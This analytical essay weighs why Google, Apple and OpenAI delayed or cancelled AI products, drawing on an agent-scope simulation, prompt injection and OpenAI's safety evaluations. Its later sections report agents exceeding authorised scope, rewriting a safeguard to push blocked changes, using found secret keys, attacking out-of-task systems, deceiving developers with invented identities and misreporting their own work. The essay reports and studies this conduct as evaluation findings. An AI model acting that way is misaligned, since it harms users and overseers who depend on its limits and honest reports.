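A firm can change an agent's behaviour without changing the model. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and 415 contacts on file. An agent had to email a quarterly update to clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. Only 14 people qualified. A simulated manager then complained repeatedly that the number was too low, but never told the agent to break a rule.

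In one version, the agent's standing instructions named the three conditions a recipient had to meet. In the other, they said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. The model, data and pressure were the same. After six complaints, the agent had contacted people who did not qualify in four of 15 runs with the conditions stated, and in 13 of 15 without them. The worst run reached 220 people. (The paper's headline comparison gives two runs instead of four, a figure that matches a milder version with three complaints.)

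Voroshilov then added controls that repeated the agent's purpose at every turn, kept the search tool from returning contacts who did not qualify, checked each email before it went out, and logged everything.

| Controls in place | Runs that searched too widely | Runs that contacted the wrong people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Purpose stated once | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Log and final check | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
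| Purpose at every turn, log and final check | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All four controls | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Voroshilov concludes that deployment practice mattered far more than the choice of model. The experiment shows that practice matters a great deal, but it offers little support for the comparison, because nearly every run used the same DeepSeek model and the only others were two shortened runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kelly and colleagues did compare models and found strict scores ranging from 19% to 92%. Voroshilov also designed the controls and discloses a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

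Zero breaches in 15 runs is weak statistical evidence, since a true breach rate as high as 18% would produce that result one time in 20. The better reason to trust the search tool is that it is ordinary software. It returns only the contacts who meet the conditions, which an engineer can confirm by reading the code. The stated purpose can't be confirmed this way, because it works only if the model follows it.

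### What narrowing a product buys and costs

A firm that cannot constrain a model tightly can build a narrower product around it, with fixed tasks, few permissions and human approval for important actions. Each of these measures shifts some control from the model to software or people that the firm understands better.

Giving a model a fixed task reduces the number of things that can go wrong. If a model sorts customers' letters into complaints, refunds and everything else, and the surrounding program rejects any other output, only three outputs can get through. The firm then knows, without testing samples, that a customer will never receive an insult. It still has to measure how often the model picks the wrong category. Restricting the output also does not stop prompt injection, since a sentence hidden in a CV could still make a screening model approve an applicant it would otherwise reject.

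Constraining a language model this tightly removes most of what makes it worth having. The letter sorter cannot answer an unexpected question, and its maker has to foresee each task, much as the developer of an Alexa skill does.

Permissions matter most for agents. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a working database despite instructions not to. If the assistant had lacked permission to delete anything, its disobedience would have done no damage. A firm can test whether an agent stays within its authorised scope, but the test only estimates how often the agent strays. Withholding a permission blocks the forbidden action every time, provided that the software enforcing the limit has no faults.

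An agent with fewer permissions can also do fewer useful jobs, since one that cannot delete files cannot clean up a disk. A badly placed limit can waste effort too. When Voroshilov's agent had only the log and the final check, it tried to email the wrong people between two and 12 times a run, and the check blocked every attempt. These runs took 38 to 51 steps, and two ended without sending any email. Runs with all four controls took 19 to 25 steps. Telling the agent its purpose and restricting what it could see led to shorter runs and was more dependable than stopping it at the last moment.

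Human approval can catch errors that software cannot define. If a model proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 times and a reviewer misses one in ten of those, a harmful action goes ahead only once in 10,000 times. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Kelly and colleagues give some reason to think they are, because people and models struggled with different subjects. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, where the models often failed.

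Reviewers also need to see the information that would reveal a problem. In Voroshilov's simulation, every email was accurate and well written, so a compliance officer reading them one at a time would have approved them all. The problem was the list of recipients. Hong Kong's financial regulator requires people to review AI output in high-risk uses before it reaches the user, but such a review would not have caught this breach unless the reviewer also saw that list. The model must also be unable to skip the approval step. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, once bought something without the user confirmation it was supposed to get.

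Human approval is slow, which limits how much of a product it can cover. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each decision, checking 100 million conversations a day would take more than 100,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Checking only the one in 10,000 that involves a payment, a deletion or a message to a stranger would take about ten people.

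## Whether lack of control explains what Google and Apple held back

Nobody can guarantee how a language model will behave, and narrowing a product makes it much less useful. A firm that says it is waiting for control could therefore wait a very long time. Sceptics doubt that lack of control is why firms hold products back.

Sceptics argue that a firm has a reason to blame a lack of control whether or not that was the cause. The explanation sounds responsible, and outsiders cannot check it before the product is released. Shareholders would be less happy to hear that the product threatened advertising income or did not work. Sceptics can also argue that, when money is at stake, neither Google nor Apple acts as if control were a condition of release. Google kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public for years, citing safety among its reasons, then announced a product based partly on it about ten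 weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Apple advertised a new version of Siri on television before the software was ready.

The sceptics say a firm may instead have held back a product because it threatened the firm's main business, worked too badly to sell, cost too much to run, or risked bad publicity.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Any of these explanations could account for the same delay and the same press statement. They have different implications for what should end the delay and what the firm should be willing to do in the meantime.

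| Explanation | What should end the delay | What the firm should do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened business | A rival starts taking the customers anyway | Release the product freely wherever it does not compete with the firm's own sales |
| Weak product | The product works for ordinary, well-meaning users | Rebuild it, or buy better technology from someone else |
| Cost | Computing gets cheaper, or customers pay | Allow small trials, and ration use |
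| Publicity | A rival makes the embarrassing mistakes first | Show rehearsed examples, and react to scandals even if the model has not changed |
| Lack of control | Better safeguards, or a narrower product | Release limited versions, and hold back even a model that usually works well |

Lack of control explains a delay if, all else equal, the firm would have released the product had it been able to keep it within limits. The same test applies to the other explanations, and more than one can pass it. Suppose a launch would bring in $5 million, but the firm expects to lose $3 million through the model's misbehaviour and $3 million in advertising. The firm holds the product back, but would launch it if either problem were solved. If the launch would bring in only $2 million, solving one problem would not be enough. Each problem would stop the launch by itself, so executives could truthfully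 give either as the reason.

Fear of bad publicity is hard to separate from lack of control as a reason to hold back a chatbot, because a firm that could prevent embarrassing output would have much less bad press to fear. Without that control, the firm expects its chatbot to write something awful, and it minds partly because of the publicity. The two reasons can be distinguished when press attention changes but the model does not.

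### LaMDA, from Meena to Bard

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer working on YouTube, began building a chatbot, originally called Meena, as a side project in about 2018. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* follows the project to early 2023, relying largely on former employees and unnamed people who knew about the decisions. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind programs like ChatGPT, later joined the team. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications.

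| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Google publishes a paper on Meena, which had learned from 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Its leaders reject a limited release. |
| From 2020 | De Freitas and Shazeer try to get the chatbot into Google Assistant, and the Assistant team experiments with it. |
| May 2021 | Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presents two prerecorded conversations with LaMDA. |
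| Late 2021 | De Freitas and Shazeer leave and found the chatbot company Character. |
| May 2022 | Google presents AI Test Kitchen, a constrained version of LaMDA. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT. |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard and says it is already testing it. |
| March 2023 | Google releases Bard to the public. |

Google's 2020 refusal to release its chatbot Meena is the most informative of these decisions. Meena's team wanted a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, told Fox Business that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer also unsuccessfully asked Google to let outside researchers use it.

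A small trial for researchers would have cost Google little and taken almost no searches away from it. If each reply cost one cent, to use an invented figure, a thousand researchers asking for 100 replies a day would have cost $1,000 a day, compared with $10 million for a billion replies. The product's faults need not have prevented a trial either, since researchers often want to study the faults of prototypes. So publicity and lack of control are more likely reasons for refusing even a small trial. OpenAI's contracts for GPT-2 had shown how a firm could limit publicity by vetting researchers and reviewing their papers before publication. Google was therefore more cautious than supporters of access control would have asked it to be.

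### What Google's own people said

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* (2022), Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google had to move conservatively because of its size and the "reputational risk". The worry was that a chatbot would give plausible but badly wrong answers. Dean said Google had mostly used language models "under the covers" until then and wanted to use them more prominently in its products. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes Dean comparing Google with a "small startup", which could move less conservatively.

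This matches the earlier comparison, in which the same failure harms a famous firm more than a start-up. Shazeer's career also fits. In an interview quoted by Fox Business, he said that he and De Freitas had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Character released its chatbots in 2022, while LaMDA was still mostly unavailable to the public. The same people were willing to release similar technology once they had left Google, so the technology alone cannot explain Google's caution. But a start-up has neither a famous name to damage nor a search business to protect, so Character's example does not show which of the two held Google back.

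Nemade gave a blunter account in October 2023. Kantrowitz's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* reports that Nemade thought the main obstacles were public relations and the memory of Tay, Microsoft's disastrous Twitter chatbot. This is consistent with what he had said about the AI principles, because Google's leaders gave the principles as their reason and he thought they were worried about public relations. Nemade knew about the 2020 refusal at first hand, but he had left the project before most of the later decisions.

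Events in 2022 offer some support for the publicity explanation. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe that LaMDA was sentient and later published conversations with it. He told Fox Business that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference that May, but decided against it after his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. A colleague's opinion does not make a model less safe, so if Lemoine is right, Google was reacting to attention. However, Google had dismissed him by the time he said this, and it did present AI Test Kitchen at the conference. His account is consistent with that presentation only if the cancelled version was less restricted than AI Test Kitchen.

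Pichai gave his account in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison of Stripe. He called LaMDA an early version of ChatGPT. He said Google had constrained AI Test Kitchen because it had no complete version of LaMDA trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. He said the version he had seen was "a lot more toxic" and that Google could not have released it. He added that Google may have set a higher bar because it was used to measuring the quality of search results.

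The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presented this as a decision to put safety before speed. But Pichai also said that the value of such a product had not been entirely obvious. He added that OpenAI may have seen a signal in programming that Google missed, because each new model improved more visibly at writing code than at writing prose. One of his interviewers recalled that even OpenAI had launched ChatGPT quietly, in the week of Thanksgiving. Google may therefore have underestimated demand, a less flattering explanation that neither the sceptics nor the defenders of caution usually offer.

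Pichai was speaking more than three years after the event, and he has an interest in making the delay look deliberate. His admission that Google may have missed something makes the rest of his account more believable. But he doesn't explain why Google, with so many researchers, had not trained a complete version of LaMDA with human feedback. A firm can lack control of a product because control is hard to achieve or because nobody has made it a priority. If Google had expected a chatbot to make more money, it might have done the training sooner.

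### Did a chatbot threaten search advertising?

Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, mostly from search advertising. Someone who gets a full answer from a chatbot has less reason to look at a page of links, some of which advertisers have paid for. Microsoft was eager to add OpenAI's tools to its workplace software, but the benefits were less clear for Google, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. The financial analyst Brian Nowak, quoted in TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*, described a persistent fear that language models would replace Google as people's way into the internet.

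According to Fox Business, current and former employees said that Google executives also feared what public demonstrations of AI might do to the company's reputation and its search advertising. This evidence is ambiguous, because a chatbot could reduce advertising income in two ways. It could answer questions that people would otherwise have typed into the search box, or it could be wrong so often that people stopped trusting Google. Only the first is the sceptics' explanation, since the second is a worry about losing income because the chatbot can't be controlled.

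Protecting search does not seem to have been Google's main reason for holding back LaMDA. Nemade's team had ideas that would hardly have competed with search, including video game characters and a bot that would phone people to get them out of awkward situations, but Google still did not release LaMDA. Google was also working on bringing the technology into search itself. Elizabeth Reid, the vice president in charge of search, told Fox Business that Google had been demonstrating such products internally since early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

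Microsoft's conduct, however, suggests that fear of bad publicity was not enough to stop a large firm with little to lose in search. Microsoft was as famous as Google and had more reason to fear bad publicity after Tay, but it had much less search income to lose. In February 2023 it put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. The comparison is weaker because Microsoft acted after ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted a chatbot, and announced its product in the same week as Google.

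Dexter Thillien of the Economist Intelligence Unit, quoted in Fortune, thought ChatGPT was not a serious threat to Google's search business because its answers were too inaccurate, outdated and expensive to produce. Cost could well explain why Google did not answer every search with LaMDA, but not why it refused a few researchers.

### The launch after ChatGPT

If Google had been waiting for control, its model should have changed between December 2022, when Dean urged caution, and March 2023, when it launched Bard. Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, and it may have trained the model further that winter. But Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* cites Bloomberg reports that employees who tried Bard in February warned it was not ready, and that Google overruled a formal risk assessment in March. Senior managers had reportedly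 issued a "code red" in December to speed up work on AI.

A week after Google announced Bard, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, and Google's chief internet evangelist, Vint Cerf, publicly expressed similar doubts, saying that chatbots were not really ready, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Criticizing chatbots in general might have helped Google compete with OpenAI, but it was awkward when Google was about to launch its own.

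Google told Fox Business that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that because of the excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if Bard was not perfect. Google came close to admitting that the market had changed more than the model had. If the reports about the risk assessment are right, Google did not treat control as a strict condition of release.

Lack of control could still have been one reason for the earlier delay. ChatGPT gave Google more to gain from a release, since Google now risked losing users by waiting. It may also have made each mistake less damaging, because the public had begun to expect chatbots to make things up. Together, these changes could lead Google to reverse its decision even if its model behaved no better than before.

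The quick launch fits the business explanation equally well. Once another company's chatbot was available, Google gained less by protecting search from its own. Google also kept Bard separate from search at first and, according to Mollman (2023), told employees that Bard was "not search". But a firm worried about wrong answers would also have kept an unreliable chatbot away from its most trusted product. The launch fits least well with the idea that LaMDA was merely too weak, because Google released Bard while it still made factual mistakes.

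Nemade is convinced that Google would have kept holding back the technology without pressure from OpenAI. The evidence supports him on the timing, but it does not show that Google invented its safety worries, since refusing a small research trial would have done little to protect its advertising business. Most likely, Google could not keep LaMDA within acceptable limits, cared about this mainly because of its reputation, and stopped treating it as decisive when waiting became expensive.

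### The Siri that Apple announced too early

Apple had commercial reasons to release its new Siri rather than hold it back. In June 2024 it announced a version that could draw on personal information, understand what was on the screen and act inside apps. For example, a user could ask for the podcast that "Joz" had sent, and Siri would find it in a message or an email and perhaps play it. Apple made these abilities a selling point of the iPhone 16. On 7 March 2025 it admitted they would take longer than expected.

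A threat to Apple's business does not easily explain this delay, because Apple had every reason to deliver what it was already advertising. The delay led to criticism and lawsuits.

The best evidence about the cause comes from a private Apple meeting. The Edge Malaysia's *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025) carries Bloomberg's report of what Robby Walker, a senior director, told the Siri team that month. Walker said that the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, and that Apple's competitors might have launched features "in this state or worse". He was talking to his own demoralised staff, so he had a motive to praise their standards but little reason to invent a poor success rate.

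In June 2025 Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, and its marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, gave a similar explanation in public. Ulanoff (2025), in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*, reports that Apple had planned two versions of Siri's underlying design. The first was working when Apple announced the features, and the company expected to release them by December 2024 or, at worst, the following spring. Months of work improved this version but did not make it good enough, so Apple turned to the more ambitious second one. Joswiak told Joanna Stern, in The Wall Street Journal's *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More* (2025), that releasing a product with an unacceptable error rate would have disappointed customers more than the delay did.

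Both men denied that Apple had shown a fake. Federighi said the company had filmed real software with a real language model. Bloomberg had reported that Apple had only a barely working prototype and showed a video mock-up. A prototype that handles a few prepared requests and fails on most others could fit much of both accounts. Pixel Envy's *Apple Insists It Had a Working Version of Personalized Siri Features* notes that Federighi was not interested in demonstrating either version.

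The executives' account also changed. Federighi said in 2025 that the second design extended the first rather than starting over. In 2026 Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri the year before, said his team had dropped a working version and "tore it to the ground" (TechRadar, 2026), though he may have been describing a later decision. In both accounts, the version Apple dropped was not good enough.

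Poor management may help explain Apple's delay. Fortune described complaints inside Apple about a lax attitude that slowed engineering. According to PhoneArena, senior executives met in early 2025 and concluded that Apple had a leadership problem in AI. About a decade earlier, Apple's leaders had shown no interest in Rockwell's five-year plan to overhaul Siri. If these reports are right, some of the delay came from how Apple organised the work and might have happened even with a much more predictable technology.

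### Unreliable or uncontrollable

A product is unreliable if it often fails to do what a well-meaning user asks, and uncontrollable, as the word is used here, if the firm cannot keep what it says and does within limits. A torch that lights only half the time is unreliable, but it does nothing that would shame its maker. LaMDA could hold a fluent conversation about philosophy and still produce text that Google could not endorse.

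Walker's figure measures unreliability, but he did not describe what happened in the other 20% to 33% of cases, so it is unclear how much the figure also shows about control. A reply that Siri could not find the podcast would have lost the user a few seconds, while sending a private photograph to the wrong person would have been a much more serious problem for Apple.

Suppose Siri received 100 million of these requests a day and failed at 20% of them, and one failure in 100 was a harmful action. Siri would then take 200,000 harmful actions a day. If Apple raised the success rate to 99% and the same share of failures were harmful, Siri would still take 10,000 a day. Users would find the product much better, but a firm that insisted on control might still refuse to release it.

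The two problems can have the same cause. Federighi told Stern that Siri failed when people got "off the beaten path", since they might ask for anything and the answer could depend on whatever data was on their phone. Apple could no longer list the requests in advance, as it had with the old Siri, and the same difficulty makes a language model's behaviour hard to constrain. Lack of control therefore partly explains the delay, although Apple's executives were talking about features that did not work well enough, not ones that did something dangerous.

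MacRumors' *Apple's ChatGPT Rival Moves Forward, But Siri's Future Still Uncertain* summarises another Bloomberg report, about a larger model that Apple was testing to compete with ChatGPT. It mentions concerns that the model invented answers and, separately, "philosophical differences" among executives. Bloomberg did not explain what the differences were, so they may not have been about whether to release a model that makes things up.

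### Security as the hidden obstacle

Prompt injection would be a clearer case of lost control. The day after Apple announced the delay, Willison (2025) wrote in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* that he had a hunch security was the reason, since the planned Siri would read private messages and act on them.

If this explanation is right, Apple would have held the features back even if they had worked perfectly for honest users. Nothing in Walker's account suggests that, and within a week Willison (2025) discussed a simpler cause in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*. He wrote that features that fail so often are unacceptable in a consumer product, and guessed that reliable results are harder to get from the small models that run on a phone. Apple's executives did not mention prompt injection in their interviews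 that June, but they might have left it out even if it was a reason, because admitting an unsolved security problem would have been worse than admitting to bugs.

Apple eventually released an assistant with this combination of abilities, even though prompt injection still had no complete solution. It may have found safeguards it thought sufficient or decided to accept the risk. Either way, security concerns did not permanently prevent the release, and no public evidence shows that they caused the delay in 2025.

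### The turn to Gemini

In January 2026 Apple confirmed that the new Siri would use Google's Gemini technology, which Apple called "the most capable foundation" for its models. According to The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026), the custom Gemini model has 1.2 trillion parameters, 400 times as many as the 3-billion-parameter model Apple ran on its devices in 2025.

Apple chose a much more capable model, as a firm with a weak product should. It would have had less reason to do so if it had mainly lacked control, because a model that can do more for users can also do more that the firm does not want. Apple also did not make the assistant narrower. The new version, Siri AI, answers general questions from the web, holds longer conversations and has its own app.

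Better technology from outside may also have made the original features practical. In June 2026, Willison thought they at least looked feasible, partly because models that can read a screen had matured a lot over the previous two years. An assistant that reads the screen does not need every app's maker to write special code for it. A more capable model can also be somewhat easier to control, because it is less likely to misunderstand a request and do the wrong thing by accident, but greater ability does not solve the problem of hostile instructions.

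### What Apple has released

Apple began offering Siri AI in English, as a beta, on 14 September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Apple launches Siri AI into beta* (2026). It added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Apple Adds Five Languages to Siri AI Beta Through 27.2 Updates* (2026) reported that Apple still classed them as beta.

According to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026), Siri AI also needs a fairly recent device, such as an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and is not available in China while Apple works through regulatory requirements. Some of Apple's AI features, including image generation, have daily limits because they rely on powerful servers, though most paying iCloud+ subscribers can use them more. The daily limits are a sign that cost affects how much AI Apple offers, but not that it caused the delay.

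Reviewers found the product useful but not outstanding. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, judged its models well behind those of the leading laboratories. He thought it made up for this by being built into the phone, having information about the phone's owner and working inside apps, a combination no other company could match.

That advantage is central to Apple's dispute with the European Union, where Siri AI is available on Macs but not on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, a law meant to open the largest technology platforms to competitors. Apple says regulators would require it to give any other firm's assistant the same deep access to a phone as soon as Siri AI launched. Attackers could hijack such an assistant to steal passwords or change files. Apple offered to build an intermediary,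 the Trusted System Agent, and introduce it over 18 months while Siri AI was already available. It says the European Commission rejected all its proposals.

A lack of control over Siri AI cannot explain this restriction, because Europeans can use the same assistant on a Mac. The remaining explanations are that Apple lacks control over other firms' assistants and that it wants to protect Siri's advantage. The security risk is real, but Apple would also benefit commercially from keeping rivals out or delaying them by up to 18 months. Apple would have given better evidence that it cared mainly about security if it had offered to launch Siri AI and the intermediary on the same day.

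### What internal documents would settle

Most of what is known about both companies comes from executives defending a delay, former employees explaining why they left, or unnamed people talking to reporters. Statements made at the time are usually more valuable than later ones, but even Pichai and Dean made theirs to anxious employees after a rival's success.

For Google, the most useful documents would be the safety reviews of Meena and LaMDA and any forecasts of how a chatbot would affect search advertising. If reviewers approved a version and managers blocked it after reading such a forecast, the sceptics would be right. If the reviews record high rates of toxic answers and nobody mentioned advertising, Google's explanation would be much stronger. Comparing the overruled assessment of Bard with the earlier reviews would show whether the model had become safer by March 2023 or Google had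 lowered its standard.

Apple presumably has records of how the 2025 version of Siri failed. Sorting the failures into requests Siri could not complete and actions nobody had asked for would show how much the delay was due to lack of control. Apple's release requirements would also help, especially if they included resistance to prompt injection and the features failed that test. For the European dispute, the relevant documents would be Apple's security assessments of other firms' assistants and its estimates of how many customers those assistants might win.

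iDrop News' *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Explains Why Personalized Siri Still Hasn’t Launched* (2025) reported that customers in the United States and Canada had brought several class actions over the missing Siri features. Such lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents, so some of Apple's records may come out in court. But the customers complained that Apple had promoted features it did not deliver, so their lawyers have more reason to ask what Apple knew when it advertised the new Siri than why it later held it back.

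## A release cancelled over behaviour: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of how it behaved in internal tests, a more specific reason than Google or Apple gave. The model seemed likely to be much better at working without human help than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was selling at the time. But in the tests it did worse at staying within what users had authorised and at reporting what it had done. Of the main cases, this one comes closest to the argument that a firm should not release what it cannot keep within limits.

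### From the August pause to GPT-6.2

OpenAI had already slowed the development of GPT-6 Astra in August, mainly because of the model's hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of development and release while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. After a two-week pause in training, it resumed smaller projects under stricter controls but held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the main run on 28 August, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have come from that run.

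OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra in September but reserved its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November.

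Journalists disagreed about whether OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra or only delayed it. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, called the decision a delay, and Hale, in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026), expected the model to arrive late. But Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* and a New York Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) also said OpenAI would not release it.

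Later events show that "scrapped" is the right word. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares the price of GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra's, but the price of the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol's. OpenAI had therefore sold the smaller 6.1 model but skipped the large one. Customers still got a stronger Astra, two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1 Astra.

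### The two failings

Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports Jain's explanation that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One covered authorised scope, the set of actions a user has permitted an agent to take. The other covered how accurately the model reported its own actions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dental appointment to Friday, but the clinic has no free slots. The agent finds a saved password, logs in to the account of the user's partner and cancels the partner's Friday appointment to make room. It has done what the user asked but gone beyond its authorised scope. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, explained that asking a system to achieve a goal does not give it permission to do everything that might help.

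GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, sometimes overstepped in similar ways. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives examples from simulated work. When a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it found a service's secret key and used the key to read Slack messages as that service. Another user asked it to deploy emergency changes that nobody had reviewed. When a safeguard blocked the changes, Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception and tried again.

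Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026) cites reports that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to tell people about actions it had or had not taken. As an example of such misreporting, suppose a user asks an agent to check 40 receipts against a bank statement. The agent cannot open six of the files, so it checks the other 34 and reports that all 40 match.

Each failing makes the other more dangerous. If an agent oversteps in one task in 1,000 and admits it nine times out of ten, it hides one overstep in every 10,000 tasks. If it oversteps twice as often and admits it only half the time, it hides one in every 1,000 tasks, ten times as many.

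### Persistence and laziness

Jain said that OpenAI had to balance keeping an agent within scope against avoiding "laziness" when it meets friction. An agent must work through some obstacles to be useful, but one that never gives up will eventually do something its user would have forbidden. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent, according to Beaumont, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour.

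The agent often cannot tell what kind of obstacle it has met. "Access denied" may mean that a server has a temporary fault or that the owner wants to keep the agent out. Suppose an agent meets 100 obstacles, of which 90 are faults it should work around and ten are limits it should respect. These figures are invented.

| Agent | Faults it works around | Limits it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 0 of 90 | 0 of 10 |
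| Cautious | 45 of 90 | 1 of 10 |
| Persistent | 81 of 90 | 4 of 10 |
| Never stops | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Persistent, with better judgement | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 |

If developers make the cautious agent more persistent without improving its judgement, it gets past 36 more faults but breaks three more limits. To get the agent in the last row, they have to teach it to tell faults from limits.

How persistent an agent should be also depends on what it is about to do. Let q be the chance that an obstacle is a limit, B the benefit of getting past a fault, and C the harm of breaking a limit. Going on is worthwhile if

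(1 − q) × B > q × C, or q < B / (B + C)

If breaking the limit would do nine times as much harm as getting past a fault would do good, the agent should continue only when q is below 10%, and if it would do 999 times as much harm, only when q is below 0.1%. An agent can therefore retry a failed download several times, but should stop at the first sign that it isn't allowed to delete a database.

An agent can also ask the user before it acts. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that sets out when they need approval, for example before buying something. It tested the policy in simulated workplace software, using tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, caused an unwanted outcome 18.8% of the time without the policy and 8.0% with it. For GPT-6 Astra the figures were 3.4% and 3.0%. The policy prevented few of Astra's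 failures, perhaps because the model did not recognise that it needed permission. Asking more often might prevent some of the rest, but a user who has to approve every step gains little from an agent.

A more capable model does not necessarily overstep more. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but caused far fewer unwanted outcomes. Greater capability therefore did not make GPT-6.1 Astra's worse behaviour inevitable, although training it to be more persistent may have caused it.

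### How OpenAI measured scope

OpenAI's best-known test of scope grew out of the summer's incidents, in which its agents attacked another company while working on a hacking test called ExploitGym. That test requires a model to exploit software flaws to reach hidden text called a flag. OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the systems around the test, outside the assigned target. One of these systems was an internal library of Python software with a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator. Reaching the second flag took substantial effort, so a model was unlikely to reach it by accident.

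GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without the safeguards used in its products, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The system card gives 55.4% at the highest reasoning setting, and *Path to Astra* gives 56%. All three documents report that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the target. GPT-6 Astra solved 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately.

OpenAI ran several other tests. The figures below come from the system card.

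| Test | What counted as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flag | Attacking a system outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Blocked command | Retrying or evading a refusal by a second model that reviews risky commands | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | Looking for a way around an access error or policy notice | 64% | 19% |
| Message board | Following unauthorised instructions posted there | 52% | 0% |

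GPT-6 Astra was also more honest than GPT-5.6 Sol. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol left this unmentioned ten times as often as Astra did. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often.

In a simulation that tested more ordinary behaviour, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replayed past tasks from Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce the next turn. A monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 turns, or about one in 1,600. At that rate, a million similar turns a day would produce about 630 flags daily. These were OpenAI's own coding tasks, so the rate among customers may differ. Astra did draw more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and keys.

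### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra with a different simulation, and its results appear in OpenAI's system card. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not harm anyone.

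Astra attacked simulated open-source projects that had nothing to do with its task. It wrote malicious code and submitted it to a project as a contribution. It also invented identities to deceive developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. It behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they explicitly ruled out internet access.

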